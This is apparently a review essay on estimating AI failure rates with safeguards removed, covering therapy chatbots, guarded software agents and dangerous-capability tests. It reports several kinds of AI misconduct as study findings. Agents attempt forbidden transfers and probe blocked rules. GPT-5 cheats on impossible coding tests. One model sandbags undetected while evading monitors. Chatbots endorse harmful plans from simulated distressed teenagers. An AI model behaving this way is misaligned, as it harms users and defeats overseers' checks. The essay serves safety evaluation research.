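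The paper says that the chatbot operated under "continuous human oversight", but its description of the software says only that therapists could review conversations that a participant shared or flagged. The paper's averages imply about 74 conversations, of which participants shared 31, and one person shared 26 of those. If therapists saw only what participants sent them, they read no more than half of the conversations. In a focus group, some students complained that the chatbot was impersonal and repetitive, but none had used the software to report a conversation as inappropriate. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the advice was sound, because people may not object to bad advice that makes them feel better. With 17 participants, even if a perfect detection system had found no failures, the upper bound on the share of users who meet one would be 16%.

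Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, used an automatic monitor, which they set to be very sensitive. It scanned the conversations of 125 people for two weeks and alerted clinicians whenever a participant's words suggested harm to themselves, to others or from others. Ten participants (8%) triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each transcript within two hours, and none of the ten needed a phone call. The five self-harm alerts came from remarks about panic attacks, the death of loved ones or feeling like a burden, and none involved suicidal thoughts.

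The monitor looked for danger in what participants wrote and didn't judge the chatbot's replies, so the 8% isn't a failure rate for the chatbot. There is also little evidence about whether the monitor works, because the study excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks and found no case that met the threshold for outreach. If there were no real emergencies, even a monitor unable to detect them could have produced the same result. To estimate the monitor's miss rate, clinicians would need to read a sample of the conversations it didn't flag, and enough of those would have to contain real danger.

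### How often trials report their safeguards

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries, including the Woebot and Therabot trials. Most of the chatbots had at least one technical safeguard. Twelve studies trained the model further on selected material such as therapy transcripts, and nine relied at least partly on prompt instructions. Only a few studies had people watching the conversations while participants used the chatbot, and in most of the others the authors reported no human monitoring.

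Five studies excluded people because of suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. These exclusions are reasonable, but they affect the failure rate by removing the cases in which a failure is most likely to matter. A chatbot on an app store may not have the same screening.

Only two of the 21 studies, Woebot's and Therabot's, described a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 defined the term. As a result, later accounts of the Therabot trial differ. Tulbure and colleagues say it had no adverse events, while Olisaeloka and colleagues describe its 13 inappropriate replies as adverse events. In medicine, an adverse event usually means harm to a patient, so a bad reply that staff corrected in time might not count. But counting corrected replies is more useful for estimating what would happen without the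 staff.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that the extent of harm from therapy chatbots remains unclear. They found that chatbots relying mainly on prompt instructions had the most visible failures. One of them, HopeBot, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and didn't direct the user to emergency care. But studies that simulate suicidal messages will find more failures than studies that exclude suicidal users, so comparing results across studies doesn't prove that these chatbots were worse.

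### When removing protection is unethical

A direct test of Woebot's concerning-language classifier would randomly switch it off for half the users and compare the two groups' outcomes. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve this for people at risk of suicide, because the researchers would know in advance that some messages would come from people in crisis and would have chosen to let untested replies reach them. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because someone who agreed to the trial while well may be in a very different state when they need the safeguard.

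Few clinicians would expect suicidal users to benefit from losing a crisis message, but they are less certain how readily a filter should intervene. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, point out that standard filters may stop a depressed person from exploring feelings of hopelessness, because the chatbot responds only with a list of resources. A trial could therefore compare two filter settings among low-risk users while keeping the response to explicit suicidal statements in both groups.

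The objection is also weaker for other safeguards. If healthy volunteers used Woebot without its topic classifier, the likely result would be some irrelevant conversation. Staff could provide outer containment by watching these sessions and stopping them if necessary. An ethics committee should judge each safeguard by what could happen without it and who would be exposed.

Refusing to run the riskier experiments also has a downside. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a US survey in which up to one in five adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice. Many of them presumably used general-purpose chatbots with no clinical staff behind them. Their experiences could reveal failures that protected trials can't, but that doesn't justify taking protection away from someone who has it. Three methods can provide some of the missing evidence while keeping every patient's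 protection in place, and a fourth reduces protection in small steps.

### Logging replies before the filters act

The simplest method is to save every reply the model writes before any output filter can block or change it. Reviewers who don't know which replies the filters blocked can then score them all. Suppose a version of the Woebot trial had logged 2,207 delivered replies and 50 blocked ones, and reviewers judged that 12 of the blocked replies and none of the delivered ones were unsafe. The failure rate before filtering would be 12 in 2,257, or about 0.5%. The log would also show that the filters had blocked 38 acceptable replies.

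This requires little extra work from participants and exposes them to nothing new, but it creates a store of very private conversations, which participants need to know about. It also puts staff in an awkward position if a log contains evidence that someone is in danger and nobody reads it until the trial ends.

A log of raw replies has no entries for messages that an input classifier withheld, since the model never answered them. The developer could send those messages to the model in the background and hide its replies from the user, much as a hospital hides predictions in a silent-mode trial. Even then, the log wouldn't record how the conversation would have continued without the safeguards, because the user responds to the substitute for a blocked reply. Evaluators couldn't tell from the log whether the original reply would have upset the user, or whether the model would have corrected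 itself in the next message.

### Simulated patients

Testers can also play patients and deliberately raise dangerous subjects, without waiting for real patients to bring them up. Before the Woebot trial, testers took on 42 personas, each with a mental health history, a current mood and three negative thoughts to work through. They saw no guardrail violations. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such personas that would encounter one is about 7%.

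For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025), a psychiatrist, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten publicly available chatbots to endorse six harmful or unwise plans. The chatbots explicitly supported the plan in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%.

Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another human, but none supported a manic boy's wish to try cocaine. All ten responded immediately to explicit mentions of suicide, but three supported the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without detecting that she meant suicide. Woebot's classifier learned from examples labeled for "clear intent" to cause harm, so a message like hers might get past it and reach the language model.

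Clark tested the chatbots as they were available to the public, with whatever safeguards their developers had installed, so his 32% failure rate reflects any effect those safeguards had. A developer could run the same conversations with the safeguards off and measure the difference without putting a patient at risk.

The main weakness of simulated patients is that the results depend on what the researcher invents. If Clark had left out the plan to stay in the bedroom, the failure rate would have been 20%. His conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, while Therabot's users spent about six hours with it on average and may have revealed more as they came to trust it. Clark also pressed the chatbots to take a position and praised them for being helpful, which only some real teenagers would do. Because an actor can't be harmed by a bad reply, the test shows what a chatbot would say but not what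 a distressed person would do next.

### Replaying real messages offline

Offline replay sends messages from real users to a copy of the model whose replies no user sees. The researchers can turn off every safeguard, ask for 100 replies to the same message and see how often the model fails. For Woebot, they could start with the flagged messages from the 20 users. Because the model can reply differently to the same message, they would learn more this way than they would have by letting each message through once.

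Scoring thousands of replies by hand is slow, but automatic scorers make mistakes. Szoke and colleagues tested one called ASTRA on 100 conversations written by clinicians. It caught every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% (95% interval 54% to 90%) of those in which the AI therapist responded badly to such signs.

Evaluators can use these miss rates to correct a replay result. If ASTRA found bad replies in 10 of 100 replayed self-harm conversations, the total would likely be about 14, with a range of 11 to 19 based on the interval for ASTRA's accuracy. This correction assumes that ASTRA performs as well on real conversations as on invented ones, which Szoke and colleagues haven't yet tested.

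The researchers also had to change a safeguard for ASTRA, which runs on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's service. They replaced the default content filter with one that allowed descriptions of suicide and violence, because the default might have blocked some of the conversations that were most important for ASTRA to read.

Replay has the same problem with other people's reactions as the self-driving simulations did. Once the model's reply differs from the original, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense. Researchers can stop there or have another language model play the user, but then the rest of the conversation is simulated. The recorded messages also come from a protected setting. Tulbure's students knew a counselor was involved, and some asked who might see their transcripts. People may write differently when they believe nobody is watching.

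### Reducing supervision in steps

To reduce supervision gradually, staff might begin by approving each reply before the user sees it. If that goes well, they could read replies just after delivery, as in the Therabot trial, and later read only a random sample plus anything a monitor flags. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that manual review of every conversation can work at a large scale, so most successful products would eventually have to cut back on it.

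Each step needs more evidence than a small trial can provide. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than one reply in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent replies with no serious failures, which is more than Therabot produced in its entire trial.

Reading fewer conversations also makes failures harder to see. If staff had read a random tenth of Therabot's replies, they would probably have found one or two of the 13 bad ones and left the others uncorrected. A team that only counted interventions might then think the chatbot had improved. It could avoid this by estimating the total number of bad replies from the sample, or by having someone read everything a day later, though crisis alerts would still have to reach staff immediately.

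A cautious team will also start with the users least likely to be in danger. Success with them can justify less supervision for similar people, but it is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot is for suicidal users. For them, a responsible trial may never remove the human backup.

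## Software agents whose forbidden actions are blocked

Many companies now connect language models to software that can take actions, such as sending email, deleting files or changing a customer's booking. In a language-model agent, the model works through a task in steps. At each step it either writes to the user or issues a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer $500 to account B". Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step.

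An agent's requests pass through ordinary software before any action is taken, so a company can check every request and block the ones it forbids. Developers can also test agents on fake bank accounts and customer records, where a run without safeguards harms nobody. This makes it much easier to measure how often these agents fail without safeguards than to measure the same thing for a therapy chatbot.

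### Attempts and effects

The attempt rate is how often an agent tries a forbidden action, and the effect rate is how often the action takes effect. If an agent tries a forbidden transfer in 30 of 100 runs and a permission check stops all but 3, the attempt rate is 30% and the effect rate is 3%. A tester who looks only at the account balances afterward will report 3% and miss the 27 runs in which the check blocked a transfer.

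Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the relationship for a single step of a run as

$$e_t = a_t \times b_t$$

where *aₜ* is the chance that an agent still running at step *t* makes a forbidden attempt, *bₜ* is the chance that such an attempt takes effect, and *eₜ* is the chance of a forbidden effect at that step. It looks like the multiplication of an unprotected rate by a miss rate, but Bouke warns against treating *a* as a fixed property of the agent and *b* as a fixed property of its surroundings. Whether an agent tries something depends on the tools it has and on what happened to its earlier attempts. Whether it succeeds depends partly on which attempt it chose.

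### A banking agent with a $1,000 limit

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* measured both rates in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited any single transfer above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The researchers wrote 250 requests, 50 of each of five types, and gave each request to two models under three conditions. In the first, the model could only write text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the bank blocked violations.

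The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both several generations old by 2026, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. These are the shares of runs with the tool in which each model tried or completed a forbidden transfer:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
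| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. A test of its text alone would have missed the problem completely.

The 82% attempt rate and 41% effect rate mentioned earlier come from Llama's arithmetic requests. The study concludes that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. But it describes the 82% as coming from runs with blocking and the 41% as coming from runs without it. Without blocking, forbidden transfers should succeed about as often as the agent attempts them, so blocking can't explain the gap between the two rates.

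A mismatch in denominators might explain the reported 41% effect rate without blocking. Each condition had 50 runs for this type of request, but the study's stated sample size is 100. Suppose Llama broke the rules in 41 of the 50 runs with blocking and in 41 of the 50 without. The attempt rate would be 82%, and so would the combined rate, as in the table. Dividing the 41 violations that took effect by all 100 runs would give 41%. The published figures are not enough to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the effect rate without blocking was 82%, twice the reported figure.

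Bouke describes the pair as coming from the same runs, but the study's text contradicts this. The same review includes a clearer example, an evaluation in which 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and only 3 carried one out.

The banking study also shows how an attempt count can miss violations. When asked to move $2,000 as an "internal correction", the model refused in the text-only condition. With blocking, it tried to send the full amount at once and failed. Without blocking, it sent two payments of $1,000. A simple check that compares each payment with the limit would let both through, so a tester who counts blocked calls as attempts would record none. The study assumes that its checks recognize every violation, but acknowledges that checks in real systems may not.

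This example is also odd because the model's first action differed between the two tool conditions. The researchers say the model saw the same information in both, and they set it to pick its top-rated output every time, so its first action should have been the same. Either the conditions differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, or the model's output wasn't fully repeatable.

### How a block changes the rest of the run

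Even a perfect record of the forbidden actions an agent attempts while blocking is active doesn't give its failure rate without blocking, because the agent may behave differently after a block. Suppose an agent pays invoices in 100 runs and, if nothing stopped it, would make three forbidden payments in each of 20 runs, for a total of 60.

| What happens after a block | Forbidden attempts in the log | Runs with at least one attempt |
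|---|---|---|
| No blocking, for comparison | 60 | 20 |
| The agent tries each blocked payment once more | 120 | 20 |
| The agent avoids forbidden payments after the first block | 20 | 20 |
| The first block ends the run | 20 | 20 |

Blocking can double the number of forbidden actions an agent attempts or cut it to a third. The share of runs with at least one attempt stays at 20% in either case, because blocking can only affect what the agent does after its first attempt. Testers who must keep blocking on should therefore report that share along with the total number of attempts.

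The share is a good estimate only if the safeguard recognizes every forbidden attempt and doesn't disrupt the run earlier by blocking something harmless. The agent also must not have adapted to the safeguard beforehand, as robots trained behind a filter can. The share doesn't measure how much damage the agent would do. Without blocking, the agent in the example would make three forbidden payments in each of the 20 bad runs.

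Test environments handle blocked actions differently. In *OSGuard*, the agent receives an explanation when the guardrail rejects an action and can propose up to two alternatives. If the guardrail rejects those too, the run ends. Other test environments let the agent continue. Bouke cites a study of coding agents under strict permissions in which an action was blocked in 33% of 2,051 trials. Those agents tended to "grind into timeouts or wrong solutions rather than stopping early".

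Persistence also weakens an imperfect safeguard. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 5% chance of trying something forbidden and a 10% chance of finishing its task, and that the run lasts at most 20 steps. A forbidden action that takes effect ends the run, while a blocked one lets it continue. If *e* is the chance of a forbidden effect at each step and *h* is the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason, Bouke's formula for the share of runs with a forbidden effect within *K* steps is

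$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

With no guardrail, *e* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.15, so 32% of runs end in a forbidden effect. A guardrail that misses 10% of attempts lowers *e* to 0.005 and *h* to 0.105. The formula then gives a protected failure rate of 4.2%. This is higher than the 3.2% obtained by multiplying 32% by the miss rate, because an agent may try again after a block.

The difference grows when a task is impossible and the agent never gives up. With the same guardrail, 9.5% of such runs end in a forbidden effect within 20 steps, and 39% within 100. The formula assumes the chances stay the same at every step, but a real agent's response to a block could easily change them.

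### The same tasks with and without a guardrail

The most direct comparison is to give an agent the same tasks with the guardrail on and off. *OSGuard* does this with 45 computer tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete in their original form. It adds something to each task that a careful agent should leave alone. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all the history completes the task but counts as an unsafe completion.

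The unguarded agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the strongest guardrail tested, which was based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely (33.3%), and the guardrail halted the other 2 runs. Outcomes changed on only three tasks. One went from unsafe to safe, and the guardrail halted the other two, one of which had been unsafe without it and one safe. A difference of two unsafe completions in 45 tasks could easily be due to chance.

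The same guardrail caught roughly 70% of unsafe actions in a separate test that presented actions one at a time, but in full runs it prevented only 2 of 17 unsafe completions (12%). This is partly because actions from the modified tasks were harder for every guardrail to judge. A miss rate measured on single actions therefore can't be assumed to hold for whole runs.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which are rules written as ordinary program code. One rule checks that a customer owns a ticket before the agent can cancel it. To measure violations without protection, the researchers kept the guardrails running but had them log forbidden calls instead of blocking them. This directly measures the unprotected violation rate for the rules that the code covers.

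Some rules needed information the agent didn't normally supply, such as the customer's ID. Asking for it during the run could have reminded the agent to check who owned the ticket, so the researchers paused the run, went back to the point before the call, and asked the model to make the call again with the extra field. They used the answer only to check the rule, then resumed the run with the original call.

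| Test | Runs with a violation, no blocking | Tasks completed, no blocking | Tasks completed, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

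For medical records, the researchers also replaced the agent's eight specialized tools with two general-purpose tools for sending web requests. Violations then occurred in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with manipulative users. The specialized tools had apparently prevented some violations even when no guardrail was blocking actions.

In 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, the replay couldn't show whether the agent had broken a rule, so the true violation rate could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. The tests cover only rules that code can enforce, which were 74% of the requirements the researchers examined, so an agent that invented a fact for a customer could still count as safe.

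Hong and colleagues report a violation rate of 0% in every test with blocking on. This follows from the design, since the guardrails reject every call that breaks a covered rule. The paper doesn't report how often the agents still attempted such calls. The gains in completed tasks are more informative. They were statistically clear for the in-car assistant and for medical records compared with the same eight tools, but not for airline bookings. The researchers suggest that an error message explaining the block helps the agent find a permitted way to finish.

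A guardrail can reduce unsafe actions overall without reducing them in every type of task. *RAIL Guard* reports a test by the company that develops the guardrail. When the guardrail checked only the agent's text, unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 8.1% overall but rose from 4.5% to 6.5% in financial tasks. The financial percentages are consistent with about 9 and 13 unsafe runs out of 200, so the increase may be chance. *RAIL Guard* suggests that the check may have interfered with legitimate financial calls, but that would explain unfinished tasks better than extra unsafe actions.

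An agent blocked from one action may also have tried a worse one. The company looked for this in a different condition, where the agent revised its plan after a blocked tool call. None of the 31 revisions switched to another unsafe call. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, and the result doesn't cover the text check that preceded the increase.

### Removing safeguards one at a time or together

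Most real agents have several safeguards. To learn which ones are worth keeping, a tester can remove one at a time, keep only one at a time, or test every combination, and these methods can give completely different answers.

Suppose an agent manages customer records behind a permission check and a human approval step. In 1,000 runs, it tries 80 forbidden deletions. Each safeguard stops 76, and both miss the same 4.

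| Permission check | Human approval | Forbidden deletions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 |
| Off | On | 4 |
| On | Off | 4 |
| Off | Off | 80 |

Removing one safeguard at a time makes both look useless, as with the two filters described earlier that miss the same answers. But if a tester keeps only one safeguard on at a time, each prevents 76 deletions. Both findings are correct because a safeguard's contribution depends on what else is switched on. The tester needs the whole table to see that the company can drop either safeguard but not both.

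Averaging a safeguard's contribution over the two possible orders of removal gives a single number for each safeguard. Removing either one first adds no deletions, and removing it second adds 76, so the average is 38. The two averages add up to the 76 deletions that the safeguards prevent together, which makes them useful for dividing a budget, but they don't predict the effect of an actual removal, which adds either 0 or 76 deletions.

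Testing every combination of *k* safeguards takes 2ᵏ configurations, which is 8 for three safeguards but 1,024 for ten. A tester could use fewer configurations by testing only all on, all off, each one off and each one alone, which takes 2*k* + 2 configurations, or 22 for ten safeguards. These tests would reveal overlap between safeguards that work well alone but seem to add nothing to the full set. To learn which ones can replace each other, the tester would also have to remove them in pairs, which adds 45 configurations for ten safeguards.

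Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, designed an ablation for an agent inside a working customer-management application. Three switches turn off the main safeguards:

- a filter that hides actions the user has no permission to perform
- validation of the details the agent supplies
- a confirmation step that holds sensitive workflows until the user approves them

They planned to turn off one safeguard at a time and repeat the relevant scenarios three times, but left that for future work. Instead, they compared only two setups, one with all three safeguards on and one with all three off, using GPT-4o-mini and running each of 25 scenarios once.

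In 25 runs with the safeguards on, the agent completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. In 25 runs with them off, it completed 17 and made 2 unsafe changes, both to the wrong customer's records. These samples are small, so the results are compatible with a true rate of unsafe changes of up to 11% with the safeguards on and from about 1% to 26% with them off.

The experiment showed that the permission checks overlap. With the permission filter off, the agent tried all three actions that the user wasn't allowed to perform, and the application's own authorization check stopped every one. The validation step also contains a permission check. Turning off only the filter would therefore leave two other checks in place, and the number of unauthorized changes would probably stay at zero. The planned test would still have detected the filter's effect, because it would have counted how often the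 agent proposed unauthorized actions.

Wrong-customer errors would be harder to trace. Sohail and Haider say that both the confirmation step and asking the user which customer they mean can catch these errors. If either is enough on its own, removing one at a time could make both look useless, as in the example above. The detailed plan also tests the removal of each safeguard only on the kind of request that safeguard targets, so it might never show that confirmation catches wrong-customer errors in simple updates.

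The paper treats the comparison as confirming that disabling each safeguard increased the corresponding type of failure without affecting the others, but the comparison can't establish this because all three safeguards were turned off at once. Running all eight combinations of safeguards on and off three times on each of the 25 scenarios would take 600 runs, which seems manageable for a system that needs about six seconds per action.

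The drop in completed tasks also makes the unprotected rate harder to interpret. Every multi-step workflow that skipped confirmation failed, and an agent that can't finish a workflow has fewer chances to do harm. A more capable model might complete those workflows and cause more than two unsafe changes.

*RAIL Guard* comes closer to testing safeguards one at a time, because it ran its text check and its tool-call check separately. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, unsafe actions occurred in 2.4% of cases under the text check and 6.8% under the tool-call check. With GPT-5.2, the tool-call check did better, at 5.2% compared with 7.2%. Adding plan repair to the tool-call check lowered the average rate of unsafe actions across four models from 7.7% to 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No condition combined the two checks, so the results don't show how much they overlap.

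One study summarized by Bouke, *The Missing Boundary*, varied both whether the agent's instructions kept their restrictions intact and whether the agent had a tool that could do something unsafe. Without the tool, the rate of unsafe effects was 0%, whether or not the restrictions were intact. With the tool, the rate was 9% under intact restrictions and 55% under weakened ones. A tester who weakened the restrictions only when the tool was missing would have concluded that the restrictions had no effect.

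### What 102 agent evaluations record

Few published evaluations contain enough detail for this kind of analysis. Bouke reviewed 102 multi-step agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and checked which outcomes each one distinguished.

| Does the evaluation record this separately? | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stops | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
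| Running out of budget, as distinct from failure | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Blocked attempts, as distinct from effects | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |

In a safe stop, the agent either reports that it can't complete the task within the rules or hands the task to a person, then takes no further action. The budget is the limit on a run, such as a number of steps or minutes.

Suppose an evaluation reports 60 completed tasks, 10 violations and 30 failures. If the agents in the 30 failures stopped safely, a longer budget would probably add no violations. If they ran out of steps while still looking for a way around a block, a longer budget could raise the violation rate from 10% to as much as 40%.

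An option to stop can also change behavior. ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tests that no honest solution can pass. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one set, but the rate fell to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The researchers didn't record flagging separately, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from flagging and how much from honest attempts that failed.

Sometimes an agent tries to stop and can't. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task with a command that didn't work because of a configuration error, then tried to give up seven more times. If the log recorded only the final outcome, the agent would seem to have refused to stop.

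Blocked attempts can show a change in agents' behavior that doesn't appear in the effect rate. One experiment in the review recorded no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs, whether the model used little reasoning or as much as possible. The test environment blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could take effect however often the agent tried. But agents probed the rules more often when they reasoned more.

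The review's counts are approximate. A second reader independently checked 30 of the evaluations. The two readers agreed 87% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded safe stops at all, but only about three-quarters of the time on the finer distinctions. The "no" answers also include papers that don't mention the distinction. Counting every partial or unclear answer as a yes would raise the number of evaluations that record safe stops from 26 to 38, still well under half.

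Saved logs could fill some of the gaps, because readers can often use them to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one, or a safe stop from a timeout. But only 20 of the 102 evaluations released full step-by-step records, and another 6 released partial ones.

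## Language models tested before and after safeguards are added

A test of dangerous capabilities can count a refusal as an inability, much as a log can record an agent's safe stop as a failure. These tests measure what a language model could help someone do, such as make a chemical weapon, and developers use the results to decide how widely to release the model. If the model refuses a question, a simple scoring program marks the response wrong. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so then gets the same score as a model that can't.

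### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, answers 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 40. Its score is 40%, but the refusals hide how it would have answered those questions, just as a monitor that stops a run early hides how the run would have ended. Without refusing, the model could have scored anywhere from 40% to 80%. A developer whose danger threshold is 60% can't tell from this test whether the model exceeds it.

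The same problem affects comparisons between models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. If Anthropic had left them on, any request they blocked would probably have counted as a missed flaw, and Mythos's lead would have looked larger.

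A vague or deliberately wrong answer is harder to spot than an outright refusal. Evaluators call such an answer sandbagging when the model's aim is to appear less capable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one check for this. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained versions of the tested model, the final version and a helpful-only version.

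Such a check can find reluctance that shows in the text, but a capable model's deliberate error may look just like an honest one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of its flagship model, reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't mean that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a falling score harder to interpret. When a later model's results slipped slightly on some biology tests, thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised the concern that it might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The scores alone can't show whether it was.

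### Removing the refusals

Developers deal with ordinary refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues say this model should never refuse and should be at least as capable as the released model on harmless subjects.

Some models that developers described as unrestricted still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 models Meta tested for cybersecurity "without guardrails" kept refusing requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score would remove much of the uncertainty. If a helpful-only model scores 40% and refuses 2% of questions, it would score between 40% and 42% if it answered every question, which is precise enough for most decisions.

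Anthropic's influence campaign test scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert operation to sway public opinion. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the fully trained model continued to refuse, while the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an operation by itself. The refusals alone would not have shown how capable the model was without its safeguards.

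The results had changed a little by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that its helpful-only variant was more capable at this test than Opus 5. In separate tests with longer conversations, the trained model also handled requests about influence operations less safely than Opus 5 had. Anthropic doesn't describe either change as alarming, but they are more concerning together than either would be alone, because the model's refusals became less reliable as its underlying capability grew.

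### What each pair of results supports

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after adding safeguards, because different combinations of results call for different decisions.

| Capability before safeguards | Refusal of dangerous requests afterward | Decision the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Public access and release of the model's weights are both likely to be safe |
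| Not dangerous | Weak | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous | Strong | Restricted access may be safe, but the developer should keep the weights secret and protect them from theft |
| Dangerous | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. Customers can use this to weaken its refusals, so Bowen and colleagues (third row) want highly reliable safeguards in place before a company offers fine-tuning.

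If a model is tested only with its safeguards on, strong refusals don't show whether its weights are safe to publish or need to be closely guarded, and a developer who guesses wrong can't take published weights back. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models whose weights are already public, usable dangerous capabilities rose substantially without safeguards, and rose more in larger models.

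Testing a model both before and after safeguards are added can still make it look safer than it is. Testers may miss a capability that a more skilled user would find, and attackers may discover jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) that the testers never tried. Bowen and colleagues treat both kinds of result as lower bounds on the danger and recommend a third kind of test, which measures how hard the safeguards are to get around.

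### Four models from 2024

Bowen and colleagues tried out their scheme on four models then on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they instead used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. The questions are worded harmlessly enough that the models almost never refused, so the scores give a rough lower limit on what the models knew.

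For the second measurement, GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests that a person trying to make a weapon might send. The researchers kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier labeled unsafe, and an automatic grader judged whether each model complied.

GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) apply limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both limits and falls in the bottom row of the table, so it would not have been released without better safeguards, but the public was already using it. The o1 model exceeds only the knowledge limit, so it falls in the third row. Claude and Gemini are below both limits and fall in the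 first.

These limits are arbitrary, as the summary points out, and the verdicts depend on them. If 80% on the chemistry test were acceptable, none of the four models would count as dangerous, and GPT-4o would move to the second row.

The sample of 39 requests is also too small to show whether every model is above or below the 20% limit. If GPT-4o complied with 20 of them, the 95% interval for its compliance rate runs from about 35% to 68%, clearly above the limit. But a model that complied with only 4 could have a true rate as high as 24%, so the test can't confirm that the other three were below it. The contrast between GPT-4o and the other three is the firmest finding, but it is dated and provides little evidence about OpenAI's later models, which have had different training and safeguards.

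### What was on and off in the 2026 system cards

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the companies' published reports and singled out OpenAI's o1 system card as the one with detailed results from both before and after safeguards were added. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic mostly reported results without them. System cards from the second half of 2026 describe test conditions in much more detail, but the conditions vary from test to test within the same card.

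| Model and test | Version tested | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, difficult requests based on real conversations | Trained model | System-level safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra, conversations with users under 18 | Trained model | Protections for under-18s on |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Trained model | Production safeguards, such as classifiers, off |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions (Gray Swan test) | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | On |
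| GPT-6 Astra, getting around restrictions | Trained model | System-level safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra, misleading reports about coding work | Trained model | Standard instructions against deception removed |
| GPT-6 Astra, office tasks | Trained model | Run with and without a rule to ask for confirmation |
| Claude Opus 5, harmful requests | Trained model | Run with and without the claude.ai system prompt |
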